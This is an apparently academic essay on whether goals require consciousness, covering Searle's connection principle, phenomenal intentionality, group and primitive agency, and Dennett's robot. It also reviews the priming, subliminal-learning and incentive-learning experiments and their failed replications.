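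The connection principle therefore requires only that a goal could become conscious, which implies that its owner is capable of consciousness. The goal need not be conscious, and its owner need not know about it, so experiments in which people pursue goals without noticing would not refute the principle. The principle does exclude processes that could never become conscious, such as the unconscious rules that many linguists think people follow when they speak. Searle said that these were only brain mechanisms that do a useful job, and were not mental at all.

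Searle's example of an as-if aim is water running downhill. We could say that it tries to reach the bottom, cleverly looks for the easiest way and calculates the size of the rocks. Searle thought that if the water's aim were mental, everything would be mental. That does not follow. Bennett's unity condition excludes rivers without mentioning consciousness, and so does Dennett's requirement that attributing a goal give us predictions we could not already make.

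Searle's distinction is also independent of the one between the wanderer and the route-finder. If the wanderer feels hungry and longs for food, it really wants food, even though nothing steers it there. A robot that behaved just like the route-finder but could not be conscious would have only an as-if goal. How a creature controls its behaviour would then be little evidence of whether its goals are real.

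### What "could become conscious" means

Kriegel (2003), in *Is Intentionality Dependent upon Consciousness?*, finds two claims in Searle's principle. The first is that only a being that could have conscious states can have beliefs or desires. The second, which is stronger, is that each unconscious belief or desire could itself become conscious. If a person with a conscious life had an aim that no therapy or drug could bring to mind, only the second claim would imply that the aim was not real.

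Both claims depend on the word "could". If "could" means only that there is no contradiction, perhaps even an amoeba could be conscious, and the principle would exclude almost nothing. Kriegel suggests that the word should mean "consistently with the laws of psychology".

In *What Is The Connection Principle?*, Fodor and Lepore doubted that Searle had stated any version of the principle that was both plausible and in conflict with cognitive science. They imagined a pill that lets people observe the processes by which they learn and use grammar. Linguists don't need to deny that such a pill is possible. If a pill would be enough to make a process potentially conscious, the unconscious rules they propose may satisfy the principle.

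They argued that the principle excludes nothing unless it says that the very same state that is now unconscious could have been conscious. But becoming conscious changes what a state does, and may turn it into a different state. When a word is on the tip of your tongue, you can often guess its first letter and how many syllables it has, but you can say it only once you remember it. It is unclear whether one state has then become conscious or another has replaced it, just as it is unclear whether a particular whisper could have been a shout. The same doubt applies to Russell's jilted traveller. His wish for revenge may have led him to travel round the world only because he had not noticed it, and a wish he had noticed might have had quite different effects.

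Fodor and Lepore admitted that this objection is technical. Their more basic complaint was that Searle never explained why consciousness should be what gives a state its aspect. They found it plausible that a creature incapable of consciousness could not have beliefs or desires, but said that Searle had no better explanation for this than anyone else.

### Fixing the aspect without experience

The obvious alternatives to consciousness as an explanation of what a mental state is about are the state's function and its history. Dretske's theory, for example, relies on what a creature has learned. Searle responds with an argument from the philosopher W. V. Quine. Wherever there is a rabbit, there is also a collection of joined rabbit parts. These collections cause everything that rabbits cause, so a brain state's causes, function and history seem unable to make it about rabbits rather than collections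 of rabbit parts.

Kriegel, who has some sympathy with Searle's conclusion, describes how a defender of such theories could reply. Searle thinks that a conscious thought about rabbits is about rabbits and not collections of rabbit parts. Either some natural relation between the brain and rabbits explains this, or something outside nature does. If a natural relation explains it, the same relation might hold when the thought is unconscious. Searle would presumably answer that experience is a natural feature of the brain and has its aspect without needing a relation to anything. But he does not say how this is possible, so he, like his opponents, leaves something unexplained.

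His examples also make function look weaker than it is. Water and H2O are never found apart, and nor are rabbits and their joined-up parts, so no behaviour could distinguish them. Many other aspects can occur separately. Saccharin, for example, is sweet but provides no energy, so we can test whether a rat works for sugar because it is sweet or because it is nourishing by seeing whether it will also work for saccharin. Function can distinguish aspects like these without relying on experience.

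Perhaps nothing in the rat determines whether it wants a pellet or a collection of connected pellet parts. It still has a goal, because it succeeds if it gets the pellet and fails if it doesn't. An unconscious state can be directed at something even if it is as coarse as the beliefs of Malcolm's dog.

Kriegel considers a similar position. When a fish detects a whale and flees, there may be no fact about whether its brain state concerns a whale or a collection of whale parts, so the state may not count as mental in Searle's sense. But the information the state carries can still explain why the fish fled. Searle had argued that unconscious desires must be real because we use them to explain what people do. The example suggests that a state can explain behaviour without meeting his standard for mental states.

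### Directedness that comes from experience

Other philosophers started with experience. Horgan and Tienson (2002) argued that some mental states are directed at things purely because of what it is like to be in them. They called this phenomenal intentionality.

Horgan and Tienson argue largely from examples of experience. Someone who hears "Visiting relatives can be boring" may take it to be about relatives who visit or about going to visit them, and the experience differs even though the sounds are the same. They think such experience doesn't always depend on words. A person in a workshop may reach for a tool in a cupboard while deep in a conversation about something else, and there is still something it is like to think that the tool is there. They say there is also something it is like to have wishes and other conscious desires. They appeal to experience in answering Quine too, since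 thinking that rabbits have tails does not feel like thinking about collections of rabbit parts.

They then imagine a being whose experience has always been exactly like yours, although it may be only a brain in a vat. When you seem to see a picture hanging crooked, so does the brain. Its experience is accurate only if there is a crooked picture in front of it. There is no picture, so the experience is mistaken, but it could not be mistaken unless it were about something. By the same reasoning, a brain whose experience matched that of someone running for a train would want to catch a train, even though it has no legs and there is no station. Like Woodfield's account, this view therefore deals easily with missing goals.

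Horgan and Tienson claim only that experience alone produces a kind of directedness, so on their view experience is sufficient for being directed at something but not necessary. They call this the fundamental kind and reject theories that explain all directedness by function or learning, but their view still allows an unfeeling thing to be directed in some lesser way. They don't require self-knowledge, and they allow that some animals may have states with this kind of directedness without being able to form beliefs about them.

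On a more extreme view, experience provides the only kind of directedness. Kriegel (2013) attributes this view to the nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano and says that Galen Strawson sometimes seems committed to it. It requires a desire to be conscious in order to be directed at anything, which is more than Searle required. The view is hard to reconcile with ordinary talk about sleeping people, who seem to still have their ambitions.

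Bailey and Richards (2013), in *Horgan and Tienson on phenomenology and intentionality*, object even to the modest claim. If experience determines what a state is about, any two states that feel exactly alike must be about the same thing. Bailey and Richards think the examples don't establish this, and they are especially doubtful about thoughts that go beyond perception. Their doubt matters for goals, which usually concern something the agent can't yet perceive. A traveller's tense feeling on a platform might be the same whether she hopes the train will come or dreads it. Horgan and Tienson would say that her whole experience differs in the two cases, but someone who doubts this will want a reason beyond being told to introspect again.

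### Desire and feeling

A third way to connect goals with consciousness is through what it is to want something. In *Mental Reality* (1994), Galen Strawson imagined the Weather Watchers, creatures rooted to the ground and unable to move or act. They think and feel, hope for sunshine, and are glad when it comes. He concluded that wanting something requires no tendency to act, and that its essential link is with being pleased or displeased. In 2019 Declan Smithies and Jeremy Weiss argued that desires give us reasons to act only insofar as they dispose us to feel attraction or aversion.

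These views require a goal's owner to be able to feel, but the goal need not be conscious at the time, because a disposition to feel can exist while its owner is feeling nothing. Being able to feel is a stricter requirement than being able to have experiences of some kind. In *Reality+* (2022), David Chalmers imagined Vulcans, beings that see and think consciously but never feel pleasure, pain or any emotion. He thought they could still want to advance science or help others. If he is right, goals do not require feeling, though they may still require consciousness.

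The Weather Watchers also show that a desire differs from a goal, because they want sunshine but no behaviour of theirs is directed at it. Conversely, a severely depressed man might go to his daughter's concert because he promised to, though he feels nothing at the prospect of going and expects to feel nothing if he stays at home. If he takes a bus when his car won't start, getting to the concert is clearly his goal. A defender of the feeling view could say that he would feel something if he were well, or that he acts from a commitment and not a desire. Both replies are reasonable, but the second concedes that a goal need not come from a desire in this sense.

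Timothy Schroeder offered a different theory in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004). He identified desires with the way the brain's reward system treats certain outcomes as rewards, and regarded pleasure as a common effect, so on his theory feeling is a sign of desire rather than part of it. Dickinson and Balleine's proposal that feelings teach animals what a food is worth is also compatible with this view. Feelings would help rats acquire goals, but another creature might learn what a food is worth by other means.

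### The unfeeling duplicate

Could a duplicate of a person be trying to catch a train if it worked in the same way, step by step, but had no experience? It would leave the office at five, check the time and run. If it found the underground closed, it would take a taxi. If it got a message that the friend it was going to visit had fallen ill, it would go home.

It has the goal in the broad sense, because it heads for the train by whatever route is open. It also seems to have the goal in the narrow sense, since its behaviour depends on what catching the train would now achieve. Using Dennett's intentional stance, we could predict its movements as accurately as the person's.

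Searle thought that a creature without consciousness could not have real aims. He argued that nothing about a water-seeking zombie could settle whether it sought water as water or as H2O, and that without a fact about this, it had no aim. Programming it to say that it wanted water and not H2O would not help, because its words could be reinterpreted in the same way as the rest of its behaviour.

The conclusion is too strong. Even if Searle is right that nothing settles whether the duplicate is after a train or a collection of joined-up train parts, plenty still settles that it is after the train to Leeds and not the one to York, and that it has failed when the Leeds train leaves without it. Searle would need a further argument that an aim must be perfectly definite to be an aim at all. Horgan and Tienson don't supply one either, because their brain in a vat has the runner's experience without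 the behaviour, the reverse of the duplicate.

Many people will still feel that nothing matters to the duplicate, and that nobody is really trying. They may well be right that nothing matters to it. If nothing feels good or bad to it, missing the train can't disappoint it the way it would disappoint a person. But whether its behaviour is directed at catching the train is a separate question. The word "trying" may suggest both that an outcome matters to something and that its behaviour is directed at that outcome, because both are true of the people and animals we usually describe as trying.

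The unconscious duplicate may also be impossible. Dennett thought that anything that worked like a person in every respect would be conscious. If he was right, we can't learn from the example whether anything could have goals without consciousness, but we can still use it to find out what someone's concept of a goal includes.

### Primitive agency

Simple organisms are a less fanciful test. Burge (2009), in *Primitive agency and natural norms*, argued that agency began long before beliefs and desires. He thought that a paramecium, a single-celled organism, itself does the swimming, as fish and people do, whereas shivering and sneezing merely happen in an animal. In his view, philosophers had made agency too intellectual by reserving it for creatures with mental representations.

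Pollon (2019), in *Agency in the Natural World*, explains how Burge distinguished action from other behaviour. For Burge, an action is functioning, coordinated behaviour by the whole organism that comes from its "central behavioral capacities" and not just from one of its subsystems. Eating, hunting, mating and navigating are actions. A deer that freezes in the headlights does not act, because the reflex shuts down its central capacities.

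Pollon objects that Burge never says what central capacities are in biological terms. A paramecium has no brain, and on the most straightforward biological readings, all of an organism's behaviour counts as action. Adjusting the definition to fit Burge's examples makes it rely on representations, which he wanted to avoid. Burge could reply that he was offering examples and a rough guide, not a definition. Pollon thinks this would make the account trivial, because no discovery could then count against it.

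Pollon's own proposal is easier to test. The tiny freshwater crustacean *Daphnia pulex* moves up and down in the water each day, and some single-celled algae swim towards or away from light. According to Pollon, such organisms use several senses to move towards the place that best meets their often conflicting needs. Fermín Fulda similarly argues that bacteria are agents without cognition, because they are too adaptable to be mere machines but do not respond to reasons. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, also turns to simpler behaviour, arguing that starting from human intentional action makes it hard to describe more elementary agency except by what it lacks.

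If nothing in an alga can become conscious, the alga is a counterexample to the claim that every goal in the broad sense requires consciousness, but not to Searle's claim, which was about mental states. Burge did not say that the paramecium wants to be anywhere, so he and Searle can agree about what goes on in it. They disagree about whether its swimming is already agency or only looks like it. The alga also does not show that goals in the narrow sense are possible without consciousness, because there is no need to assume that it represents an outcome and its value.

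### Companies

Companies seem to meet the narrower standard. Christian List and Philip Pettit argued in *Group Agency* (2011) that a group can be an agent in its own right. They define an agent as something that represents how things are, has motivations about how things should be, and can act on both, with no mention of experience. Their simplest example is a small robot that goes round a table setting fallen cylinders upright.

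List and Pettit deny that a company's aims are just a summary of what its members want, mainly because of a problem about voting. Suppose three directors have agreed that their company will build a factory if, and only if, demand is rising, the company has the money and it can get planning permission. They vote on each condition separately.

| Director | Demand is rising | It has the money | It can get permission | Own view on building |
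|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | yes | yes | no | no |
| Ben | yes | no | yes | no |
| Carla | no | yes | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

Each condition passes by two votes to one, so the company sets out to build a factory. If planning permission is delayed, it appeals, and if a bank pulls out, it looks for another. Yet every director thinks the conditions for building have not all been met. To predict what the company will do, we have to consider its own view and goal.

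In 2018, List tentatively argued that such groups have no phenomenal consciousness. He relied on integrated information theory, which holds that consciousness depends on how far a system's parts work as a single whole. A person's brain is much more closely integrated than a company, so on this theory the company's members are conscious but the company is not. The theory is controversial, but few people think that a company feels anything. If List is right about both agency and consciousness, a company can have goals in the narrow sense even though it cannot have experiences.

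An opponent can reply that the company's goal is real only because of the conscious people who run it. The directors understood the conditions, cast the votes and agreed to abide by the result. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks companies show that there could be goals in a world without consciousness. But an opponent who makes it is no longer claiming that the owner of a goal must be conscious, only that someone must be. The company's goal can also depend on conscious people and still be real, just as a border between two countries is real even though it depends on people's agreement.

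### Derived goals and Dennett's robot

The reply about companies relies on a distinction between original and derived directedness. The words in an encyclopedia are about things only because people use them that way. Dennett imagines putting the encyclopedia into a computer that answers questions. His opponents say the computer's apparent goal of answering correctly is derived from us. They include Searle and Jerry Fodor, who disagreed about much else.

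A derived goal, meaning one that came from somebody else, can still be a real goal, whereas an as-if goal is only a figure of speech. A river's supposed aim of reaching the sea is an as-if goal, and nobody gave it to the river. A guard dog may keep strangers out because it was trained to, but keeping them out can still be the dog's goal.

Dennett denied that there is a sharp line between original and derived directedness. In his thought experiment, you want to see the year 2401, so you plan to sleep in a capsule until then. Nobody can be relied on to look after the capsule, so you build a giant robot to carry it around. The robot must find energy, notice danger and choose what to do in circumstances that you can't foresee. Its goals derive from yours, however resourceful it becomes. Dennett argued that our own goals are derived in much the same way, because natural selection produced people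 as, in effect, vehicles for the survival of their genes. If our goals are real despite being derived, he saw no reason why the robot's couldn't be real too.

Searle's best answer is that natural selection has no aims, so we can't have borrowed ours from it. He could add that a thirsty person's desire for water is real because of what thirst is like, whatever its origin. The first point shows that natural selection is only loosely comparable to a designer. The second assumes that experience makes a desire real, which is the original point of disagreement. Dennett's argument therefore works better against those who dismiss a machine's goals because someone designed it than against those who dismiss them because it feels nothing.

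Both kinds of dismissal occur in discussions of AI. Quillette's *Do Androids Dream?* (2025) uses Searle's ideas to contrast what AI systems do with human thought. List has compared AI systems to companies, since both are non-human agents that may pursue goals without experience. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues treated consciousness and robust agency as separate reasons why an AI system might deserve moral concern. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) bases its case on desires and does not require consciousness. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) allow that a future system without consciousness might be a limited kind of moral agent, but hold that only a conscious one could be owed moral concern for its own sake. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) defines an agent without reference to experience. A person who accepts that an unfeeling system has goals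 can therefore still deny that we wrong it by frustrating them.

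## Pursuing goals without awareness: the experiments, from 2001

People can report what they are aware of, so psychologists have tested whether volunteers can pursue a goal without being aware of it. Many of these experiments use priming, which means exposing people to a word or picture and seeing whether it affects what they do next.

A participant in such an experiment may be unaware of the cue, of its influence on her, or of her own goal. Suppose a student finds the word "succeed" in a puzzle and then works unusually hard on a second puzzle. She may know that she is trying to succeed but not that the word influenced her, like the shoppers who didn't realise that the position of the stockings had affected their choice. If the word had instead flashed by too quickly for her to read, she would be unaware of the cue as well, but she could still know what she was trying to do. She would have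 a goal without explicit self-knowledge only if she didn't realise that she was trying to succeed.

None of these is the same as a lack of phenomenal consciousness. The student might have briefly experienced the word and forgotten it before the experimenters asked, or she might have felt keen without reflecting on what she was keen to do. So even a clear demonstration that people pursue goals they can't report would not show that goals can exist without experience.

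### Words in a puzzle

The best-known experiments are in *The automated will* (Bargh, Gollwitzer and colleagues, 2001). In the first, 78 people searched a grid of letters for listed words. One group's list included words such as "win", "compete" and "succeed", while the other's had neutral words such as "ranch" and "carpet". Everyone then did more word searches, and the people who had found the achievement words did better.

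Harris, Coburn and colleagues (2013), in *Two Failures to Replicate High-Performance-Goal Priming Effects*, estimate the size of this effect at d = 0.70. The statistic d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.70 means that the average person in the primed group scores higher than about 76 per cent of the other group.

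In the second experiment, priming people with the idea of cooperation made them more willing to replenish a resource they shared with others. The third tested whether the words had set a goal. A goal should grow stronger until the person achieves it, whereas the effect of merely having a word in mind should not. Bargh and colleagues put a five-minute task between the two sets of puzzles, and the effect more than doubled. They reported that in the last two experiments, primed people persisted at a task and returned to it after an interruption, both of which are typical of conscious goal pursuit.

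The students had read the achievement words, so they were aware of the cue. When the experimenters questioned them, they did not think the first puzzle had affected how they did on the second. This is evidence that they were unaware of its influence, but they could still have consciously decided to do well when they saw the words. Both groups also presumably knew they were trying to find words, since that was the task. At most, then, the first experiment showed that priming can strengthen a goal people already know they have.

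### How an unnoticed cue could work

*The Unconscious Will* (Custers and Aarts, 2010) proposed how a goal could arise unnoticed. A cue activates a representation of an outcome, such as being with friends. This representation prepares actions that the person has learned to associate with the outcome, much as the thought of picking up a cup gets the arm ready. If the person also associates the outcome with something good, the representation triggers a reward signal, which makes the person put effort into achieving the outcome. The person doesn't have to notice the cue or decide anything.

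They tested the two parts of this mechanism separately by asking people to squeeze a handgrip when a start sign appeared. Some people first saw words about physical exertion, flashed too briefly to read, and they started squeezing sooner. But they squeezed harder and for longer only if positive words such as "good" had flashed up along with the words about exertion.

In another of their experiments, the experimenters showed people unreadable words about socialising before testing their skill with a computer mouse. They said that anyone with enough time left after the test could enter a lottery for tickets to a student party. The words made people work faster, especially those who most strongly associated socialising with something good, but did not affect how motivated people said they were.

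This experiment comes closest to showing goal-directed behaviour in the narrow sense. People don't learn from experience that moving a mouse quickly leads to parties, so the participants had to combine the value of socialising with what they had just heard about the lottery. But they had heard about the lottery consciously and knew what finishing early might get them. Even if the result is correct, the unseen words may only have made a known outcome more attractive.

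In a 2007 experiment by Mathias Pessiglione and colleagues, people squeezed a handgrip for money. Before each squeeze, a picture showed whether a pound or a penny was at stake. People squeezed harder for the pound, even when the picture flashed by too quickly for them to see it. In those trials, they still knew they were squeezing for money, but not how much. Custers and Aarts themselves thought it was too early to conclude that consciousness is unnecessary for pursuing goals.

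### Failed replications

Harris and colleagues repeated the first word-search experiment and analysed the results of 98 students. John Bargh no longer had the original puzzles, so they made new ones, using the published words where they could. Each student drew a sealed puzzle from a box and solved it alone, so that the experimenter could not know which words it contained. The students who had found achievement words found an average of 17.8 of the 30 words in the later puzzles, while the others found 19.4. This difference was in the opposite direction from the original and was not statistically significant (d = −0.24).

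In a second experiment, 66 students drew their family trees for five minutes between the puzzles, because a delay had strengthened the original effect. Both groups then found 19.3 words on average.

If the true effect were 0.70, the first replication would have had a 93 per cent chance of detecting it and the second an 80 per cent chance. If it were only 0.20, each would have had less than a 20 per cent chance. The results are therefore strong evidence against an effect of the original size but only weak evidence against a small one.

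Harris and colleagues also noted that the meaning of the words might not have caused the original result. Each group in 2001 seems to have had just one version of the first puzzle. If the achievement puzzle had many words along one diagonal, and the later puzzles did too, it would have been better practice than the other group's puzzle. Bargh suggested that the replications might have failed because the experimenter was not in the room. This is possible, but other researchers have reported priming effects in online experiments, where no experimenter is present either.

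Other priming experiments have also replicated poorly. In *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*, Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues (2024) collected 70 close replications of 49 social priming findings, not all of which concerned goals. When the team included at least one of the original researchers, 12 of 18 replications produced a significant effect in the original direction, and the average effect was d = 0.40. None of the 52 replications by independent teams did, and their average effect was d = 0.002. The original researchers may know how to make the experiments work, but if so, they should be able to teach someone else.

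Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, look much more favourable. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Priming Behavior*, combined 351 studies and found an average effect of d = 0.37. *An updated meta-analysis of the primed goal-organizational behaviour relationship* (2023) gives an average of 0.44 for achievement goals.

These averages may be misleading if researchers mostly publish their successes. In an experiment with 39 people in each of two groups, the groups have to differ by about d = 0.45 for the difference to be statistically significant. If only significant results in the expected direction get into journals, every published experiment of this size will show an effect at least that large, even if the true effect is zero.

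Dai and colleagues tried several ways of correcting for this and concluded that the effect was real. A blog post, Replication Index's *Priming* (2026), disputes this. It points out that only three of the 224 reports Dai and colleagues used described preregistered studies, in which the researchers had committed to a plan in advance, and puts the average effect in these at about 0.02. Three reports are too few to settle much, but Dai and colleagues' table of earlier meta-analyses shows a similar pattern for experiments that primed people with money, where the preregistered studies found no significant effect.

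We could learn little about unawareness from the average even if it were accurate. According to Replication Index, about 84 per cent of the effects came from cues that people could see, and only about 38 per cent came from studies that carefully questioned people about whether they had guessed the purpose.

Dai and colleagues found that words for a behaviour had less effect when experimenters made that behaviour less valuable, whereas the effect of other cues, such as religious words, did not weaken. This resembles outcome devaluation, and we would expect it if the behaviour words worked by setting goals. But the evidence is limited, because about nine in ten of the studies did not vary the value of the goal.

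There is no good evidence for the original claim that a few words in a puzzle can give people a goal or make them noticeably keener to achieve one. Some other kinds of priming are reliable. For example, reading "doctor" helps people recognise the word "nurse" a moment later.

The failed replications undermine a popular argument for unconscious goals, but they are no reason to think that people always know their goals. The man who visits his rich aunt could have come to want her money over many years without realizing it, whereas the experiments tried to give people goals with a word puzzle.

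### Learning from cues nobody sees

Another group of experiments tests whether people can use cues they don't notice to learn how to get a reward. Pessiglione, Petrovic and colleagues (2008), in *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain*, had 20 volunteers gamble in a brain scanner. On each trial an unfamiliar symbol appeared for 33 or 50 milliseconds, masked by a patterned image before and after it. The volunteer then chose whether to take a risk or play safe. After one symbol the risky choice won a pound, after another it lost a pound, and after a third it made no difference. The experimenters told the volunteers to follow their intuition.

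By the end, the volunteers were choosing correctly 63 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing, and they won £7.50 on average. When the experimenters later showed them the symbols clearly, the volunteers preferred the winning symbols to the losing ones, though nobody recognised any of them. A Q-learning model, which works like the animal that learned to push the gate, fitted both their choices and the activity in the ventral striatum, a part of the brain that responds to rewards.

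Mastropasqua and Turatto (2015), in *Attention is necessary for subliminal instrumental conditioning*, also found that people could learn from unseen cues to win money and avoid losing it, but only when they were attending to the place where the cue appeared.

Experiments by Skora and colleagues from 2021 onwards suggest the opposite. *The value of consciousness* (2025) describes them as rather decisive evidence that people need awareness for this kind of learning, even when they only have to distinguish shapes. *Awareness is required for autonomic performance monitoring in instrumental learning* (2022) adds evidence from volunteers' heartbeats. When volunteers could see the cues, their hearts slowed after a wrong choice but not after a right one. They showed no such difference, and did not learn, when they could not see the cues.

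These results may conflict partly because it is hard to establish that someone hasn't seen a symbol. Pessiglione and colleagues flashed two masked symbols three seconds apart and asked volunteers whether they looked different. The volunteers got 48 per cent right, which is no better than guessing. The researchers excluded two other people who did better than chance on this test and could describe parts of the symbols. Those two had won unusually large sums, which suggests that even partial awareness helps a lot.

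The test could also have missed some awareness. Each volunteer answered 120 times, and a score of up to 70 correct answers, or 58 per cent, would not have differed significantly from chance. Someone who saw the difference on one trial in ten and guessed on the rest would average 55 per cent, and would usually have been classed as unaware. The group's average of 48 per cent makes it unlikely that many people saw the difference that often.

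A more serious worry is that the test may have been harder than the game. To compare two symbols, people had to remember the first for three seconds, whereas in the game a glimpse of one corner of a symbol could have been enough to guide their choice. People who did better on the test also tended to win slightly more (a correlation of 0.26), but with only 20 participants this could easily be chance.

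A lenient test may count people as unaware of a symbol when they are partly aware of it, which makes unconscious learning look possible. Stricter tests have the opposite problem. If experimenters make a symbol so brief or faint that nobody can detect it by any method, the brain may register too little of it to learn from, and people would fail to learn whether or not awareness matters. To show that awareness is necessary, experimenters would need evidence that the unseen symbols still registered, such as people recognising the same symbol more easily a moment later.

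Neither side has tested whether people can have a goal without knowing it. The volunteers in Pessiglione and colleagues' experiment knew that they were trying to win money, and they saw what they won and lost. They may also have learned only a habit, since nobody checked whether they would have responded differently if they had stopped wanting the money. A habit would be closer to the trained wanderer than to the route-finder.

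### Acting on what one does not see

Blindsight partly avoids the problem of faint cues, because an object can be bright and stay in view while the patient says nothing is there. When asked to guess, some patients can point to a light in the blind part of their visual field or turn their eyes towards it. But they seldom act on such an object unless asked.

Not knowing that anything is there is enough to explain this, as it is for the thirsty patient who doesn't reach for an unseen glass of water. People learn from the experimenter's request that there may be a target and what to do about it. They are then well aware of their goal, and the unnoticed visual information only has to guide the hand.

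Some patients do use this information without a prompt. A man known as TN, who had lost the main visual area on both sides of his brain, walked along a corridor and avoided obstacles that nobody had told him about. But he already intended to walk down the corridor, so the obstacles he could not consciously see changed only his route. Blindsight is therefore good evidence that people can pursue a goal using information they can't report, but weaker evidence that such information can give them a goal.

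### Learning what food is worth

Dickinson and Balleine hypothesised that, in goal-directed action, an animal learns what an outcome is worth by consuming it and feeling the effects. *"Liking" as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value* traces the idea to unfortunate experiences with food in Italy. Suppose a man eats melon for the first time on holiday and is ill that night. The next day he still fancies melon and goes out to buy some. He discovers that he no longer wants it only when he takes a bite and feels sick.

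Rats seem to learn about food in a similar way. In Heyes and Dickinson's example, thirst made rats work harder for sugar solution only if they had already drunk it while thirsty. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* describes the same pattern with hunger. Rats that learned to press a lever for food while hungry don't immediately press less when tested well fed, and rats that learned while well fed don't immediately press more when hungry. They change how much they press only after they have eaten the food in their new state. Psychologists call this incentive learning.

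The route-finder at the lever shows how this could work. Suppose it learned to press while hungry and stored a value of 10 for a pellet. It then fills up on something else, so a pellet is now worth only 1 to it. If its planning can't directly account for its full stomach, it multiplies the 0.5 chance of a pellet by the old value of 10 and gets 5. That is more than the 1 it gets from grooming, so it presses. Once it eats a pellet while full, it replaces the 10 with 1. Pressing is now worth 0.5, less than grooming, so it grooms.

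Incentive learning also fits the usual devaluation experiments. When an animal eats its fill of the food it has been working for, it tastes that food as its value falls. Adams and Dickinson's rats repeatedly ate a food and fell ill until they refused it, so they too had a chance to taste it after it had first made them sick.

Dickinson and Balleine's hedonic interface theory holds that the feeling that comes with eating connects an animal's bodily needs to its knowledge of what its actions bring about. According to the theory, an animal needs consciousness to learn what food pellets are worth, but not to learn that a lever produces them.

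The experiments are good evidence that rats need to consume an outcome before its new value can affect what they do, but much weaker evidence that the rats need to feel anything. The route-finder in the example needed only to receive a number when it ate. *"Liking" as an early and editable draft* similarly describes incentive learning as a way for a model-based system to find out which goals may be worth pursuing. The planning system has no direct access to hunger, which explains why some signal has to pass between the two, but not why that signal has to be conscious.

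A defender of the theory could reply that in people the signal is a feeling rather than a number, since the man with the melon feels sick. Rats have similar brains, so the same may well be true of them. This is a reasonable argument about people and rats, but it doesn't show that the feeling causes the change in value. Something in the man's brain could both make him feel sick and lower the value of melon.

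If animals learn the value of food through how much they enjoy it, discovering that a new food is nourishing should make it taste correspondingly better. *"Liking" as an early and editable draft* concludes that such discoveries change the pleasure of a taste far less than they change a separate motivation, which researchers call "wanting". Changes in pleasure may therefore be too small to explain all the changes in what animals work for.

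*Animal emotion* (2018) describes a proposal to define emotion as a process by which changes in a reward's value come to control the actions an animal has learned. Rats that show incentive learning would have emotions under this definition, and so might a suitably built robot. We would still have to ask whether either of them felt anything.

*The value of consciousness* goes further than Dickinson and Balleine and conjectures that rewards must be felt to play their full part in controlling complex behaviour over longer periods. It offers this as a probable explanation of Skora and colleagues' results. But those experiments concerned awareness of the cues people had to respond to. A person can fail to see which symbol came up and still enjoy winning a pound, so the results provide little support for the conjecture that rewards must be felt.

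An experiment by Ziauddeen and colleagues comes closer to testing awareness of the reward itself. *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?* (2022) reports that people who were already full of a particular food responded differently when unseen pictures showed that they could win pizza or pie. A reward's value can apparently affect what people do even when they don't consciously see which reward is on offer.

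Dickinson and Balleine could accept this, because these people had eaten beforehand and could have felt their appetite for the food disappear. On their theory, people need that feeling to learn what the food is worth, but the stored value can later influence their behaviour unnoticed. A direct test would have to change a food's value without changing how it feels to eat it, and then measure whether people still worked less for it.

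People in Ziauddeen's experiment were also following instructions, so they had not learned the response to get the food. *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?* suggests testing whether people would find new ways to get a reward they could not consciously see, such as using their mouth when they couldn't use their hands, or moving an obstacle. If they did, they would be doing what the route-finder does when it climbs the ramp because the tunnel is blocked.
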